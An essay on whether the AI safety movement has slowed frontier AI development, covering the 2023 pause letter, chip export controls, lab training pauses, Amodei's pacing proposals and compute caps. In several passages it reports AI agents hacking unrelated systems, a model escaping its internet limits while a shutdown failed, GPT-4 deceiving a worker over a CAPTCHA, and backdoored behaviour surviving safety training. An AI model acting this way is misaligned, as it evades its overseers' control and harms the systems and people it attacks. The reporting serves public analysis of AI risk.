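Critics reply that much of this helped the companies. An AI agent that might blackmail people is hard to sell, so research that makes it trustworthy also helps make it profitable. Safety policies and reports reassure customers and officials, and David Robinson came to think that the ones written at OpenAI did this. Voluntary promises can also take the place of law. The vice-president presented the September accord as an alternative to regulation, which would have been harder if the labs had no safety teams, policies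 or outside testers to point to.

Defenders answer that the same products would have come out anyway, with less testing. They can point out that Microsoft released Bing's chatbot without fixing its strange behaviour, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 included no tests for help with biological weapons. None of these companies waited for safety researchers to make its product acceptable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all three were hurrying to catch up in a race that OpenAI, with the movement's help, had made fiercer.

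The critics are most convincing about research that makes models more obedient and reliable. Companies wanted this research, would eventually have paid for it themselves, and could sell more because of it. The critics are least convincing about tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, copy themselves or deceive people. These tests bring in few customers and sometimes delay or restrict a product, so a company under pressure has a strong reason to skip them unless someone inside the company insists on them or a law requires them.

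## Has the movement slowed AI development down?

The movement has probably slowed the leading labs by no more than a few weeks so far. No lab paused in response to the 2023 open letter. Chip export controls, which some people in the movement helped bring about, slowed Chinese labs but not the leading American ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training, and the heads of several labs called for a slower pace, but the industry kept releasing better models every few weeks.

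### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, and over 30,000 people eventually did. The signatories wanted the labs to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would check, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause.

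The labs carried on, and no government intervened. In May, Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. About a year passed before any company released a model that was arguably better than GPT-4. That gap is weak evidence of the letter's effect, since a new generation of models normally took at least that long.

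Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter, writing in Time that a six-month pause was far too little and that governments should shut down large training runs worldwide and indefinitely. The letter made slowing AI development a respectable subject for newspapers and politicians, which may have helped later proposals, but there is no sign that it delayed any model.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the American government stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Its stated reasons were mainly military, but people close to the movement had done some of the groundwork. Open Philanthropy had paid for the launch of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, with a $55 million grant in 2019, and CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2020 two CSET researchers recommended limiting exports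 of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Matheny and some of his colleagues later joined the Biden administration. America might well have acted without them, because it had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips over security fears.

The controls hindered Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the chip bans were his company's problem and money never had been. The first version of the rules left a large gap by letting Nvidia sell China a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of these. After the government closed the gap in 2023, Chinese labs used weaker or smuggled chips and rented computers abroad. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after trouble training it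 on Huawei's chips.

Four years of controls have not left China far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. A better test may be coming, because since 19 November the American government has required licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to that computing power. No one in the movement has delayed an American lab by nearly that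 much.

Export controls probably also made the race more hostile. China had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI, so the controls didn't start the competition. But China responded by limiting its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2024 it set up a chip investment fund worth about $47 billion. If the fund succeeds, China will have a supply of chips that America can't cut off.

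In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity, so these two effects can be weighed against each other. If the controls double America's lead and increase enmity by half, the winner's safety rises by a third, but if they increase the lead by a tenth and double the enmity, it falls by almost half. Several American labs are also within a few months of one another, and a longer lead over China does not widen the gaps between them. They can use that lead for safety only if they slow down together, which some of their employees asked for in 2026.

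### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and later counts were higher. They warned that labs might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. Pacing means limiting how fast the capabilities of the best models grow without halting development.

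The signatories wanted the world to have a way to slow AI development, but none of them promised to slow down. They said that competition discouraged any single company or country from slowing down alone. The list was unusual because it included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, who had worked on GPT-3, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

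OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

### The summer's pauses

The labs' first pauses followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of the model until it had the right safeguards, as its frontier safety policy required. GPT-6 Astra was available to customers by early September, so this delay lasted only weeks.

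Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models got into real computer systems during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the two pauses were a success for the July statement. The timing fits, but both companies had just had embarrassing security failures and would have needed to repair their systems even if no one had signed the statement. Roon hoped that next time the companies would act before the accident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead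 of ad hoc decisions.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" came out later that month.

Amodei said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. In that incident, a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves so that the others could succeed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

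He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some such agreements could break competition law, so governments would have to help.
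3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complied.

Amodei also wrote of the 2023 letter that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are extremely useful for such research, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

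That argument is a sensible reason to value late time more than early time, as Christiano does, but it goes too far. By early 2023, GPT-4 had already lied to a human worker during a safety test, claiming to have poor eyesight so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers published a study of models of about that generation, showing that safety training could fail to remove a hidden harmful behaviour. The labs and governments could also have used the time to work out how to verify a slowdown. More than three years after the letter, the employees who signed the July statement complained that the world still had no tools for this.

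Axios reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call on the day he published it. The three, who were old rivals, now publicly agreed with Amodei that AI was moving too fast. But none of the four controlled the others' plans, and each could keep building while waiting for the rest.

### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's most serious pause came later in September, after an internal model got around the limits on its internet access during training on the 20th and an automatic shutdown failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with software tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) quotes a statement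 in which the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that persistence against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

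Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the training pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. But OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, rivals and officials who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought training was still paused, and that OpenAI was being more careful than it was. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would need better information than these announcements provided.

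Later in October, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it favoured a mixture of joint action by the labs and government measures, and promised that concrete proposals for pacing would follow "soon".

### Anthropic's six weeks

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment.

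Unlike the summer's pauses, this one did not follow an accident. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted "proactively", and he called six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also had the leading public model, so pausing put its lead at risk. This is the clearest case yet of a lab founded over safety voluntarily slowing its own work.

Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day waiting period during which it can't use a new and significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Amodei would like a law that requires every frontier lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought these other steps mattered too, and pointed to researchers Anthropic was moving from capabilities to safety.

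### Did the frontier move?

The public saw little sign of a slowdown in autumn 2026. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, briefly led Artificial Analysis's ranking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

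These releases show that the rest of the industry kept working while one company paused. They don't prove that the pauses failed, because labs had trained many of the models before or between the pauses, and Anthropic's six-week delay can affect only models that it would have finished in 2027.

The frontier is set by the best model available, so a delay at one lab slows it only if that lab would have been first, and only until another lab releases an equally good model. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have appeared four weeks before an equally good one from Google. If Anthropic waits six weeks, Google releases first and the frontier advances four weeks later than it would have. If Google was going to be first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't affect the frontier, except perhaps by making Google feel less hurried.

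In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its other research, which can still improve existing models and find better ways to train the next one.

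A waiting period slows development more because it applies to every new model. It also interrupts the process that worries Amodei most, in which each model helps build a better one.

| Measure | What it would put off | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
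| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for waiting periods assume that labs observe the waits for as long as AI is speeding up AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland "generously" assumed a start in January 2027 and a new wait after every small improvement. All the figures are middle estimates from a model with a very wide range of possible results, so comparing the rows is more useful than looking at any one number.

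### A cap on computing power

The last row of the table comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want labs to publish how they divide their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and then shift most of that power away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, a lab starts by using 64% of its computing power for such research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety.

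With a cap of 15%, that lab would have less than a quarter as much computing power for capabilities research as before. If progress depended only on computing power, a month's work would then take more than four months. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. A cap set as a share also allows more computing power as labs buy more chips. If a lab's total doubled every year, 15% of it would match the amount in the original 64% after about two years.

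Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research) by a year. The proposal was published on 18 November 2026, which makes that starting date demanding. Labs would have to log all their computing jobs and sort them into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Safety research with useful side effects would count towards the cap, so RLHF would probably have counted. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are unclear and that they are not very confident in any one detail. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting.

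### Would China catch up?

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown because of China. He told reporters that people wanted "to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and that America would not put on the brakes. That week he had also agreed with President Xi to share information about the dangers of AI.

The objection is stronger if America's lead is small, since a large lead would give it room to slow down. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay on the American side alone could erase the lead. In both essays, he proposes keeping the chip controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

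Lifland thinks this is too hopeful. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

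Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of his disagreement with Lifland depends on how long alignment will take. If one or two extra years would be enough, a slowdown among American labs might provide most of that time. If it would take ten, a few months' delay will make very little difference, and chip controls that anger China could do more harm by reducing cooperation than good by gaining time.

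### Who gains from a slowdown?

Some of the pauses were also convenient for the labs. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the company was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A lab in that position can earn money with chips that it isn't using for training. Even under the cap that Larsen and Dean proposed, serving customers rises from 19% to 51% of the lab's computing in one version of their example.

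OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars each. Nolan thought they seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that customers left. The calls for a slowdown have already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Companies that agree to develop their products more slowly can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons.

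The labs may still be sincere. OpenAI gave up a training run that it had already paid for, and Anthropic risked its leading position. But a company will find it easiest to slow down when it has little to lose, which is also when it gives up the least progress. Audited figures on computing power would let outsiders distinguish a real slowdown from a shortage of chips.

### Is this a success for building labs?

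Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the decision to found it. The company could not have delayed a leading model if it hadn't built one, and a call to slow down is much harder to dismiss as ignorance or envy when it comes from the head of a leading lab. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. The White House accord of September encouraged labs to let in outside evaluators, which resembles the first of his three steps.

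But Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company has more influence on others' safety, though one in second place still has some. Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against Anthropic's strategy. He argues that a lab that can set an example from second place doesn't need to push the frontier, and that pushing it makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also thinks Anthropic's own safety practices are still woefully inadequate.

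So far, the movement has slowed AI development much less than it has sped it up. GPT-3 probably sped up AI by about a year, and Anthropic's coding agents may have added several months, while the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay slowed AI by two or three days. Time near the end may be worth more, but it would have to be worth a hundred times more for those few days to make up for a year. A cap that held for a year would change the balance, as would a law like the bills now before Congress. Both would depend on governments or on several labs acting together.

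The labs' influence could help bring about an agreement to slow down. Their leaders can tell officials what is happening inside, and staff can resign in protest, as Coxon did. But fear of AI also helped create some of these labs, and each one is another company that has to agree. A practice such as letting in evaluators can spread through recruitment because rivals can copy it with little effort. A six-week delay would make a rival lose time that it may well prefer to use to overtake Anthropic.
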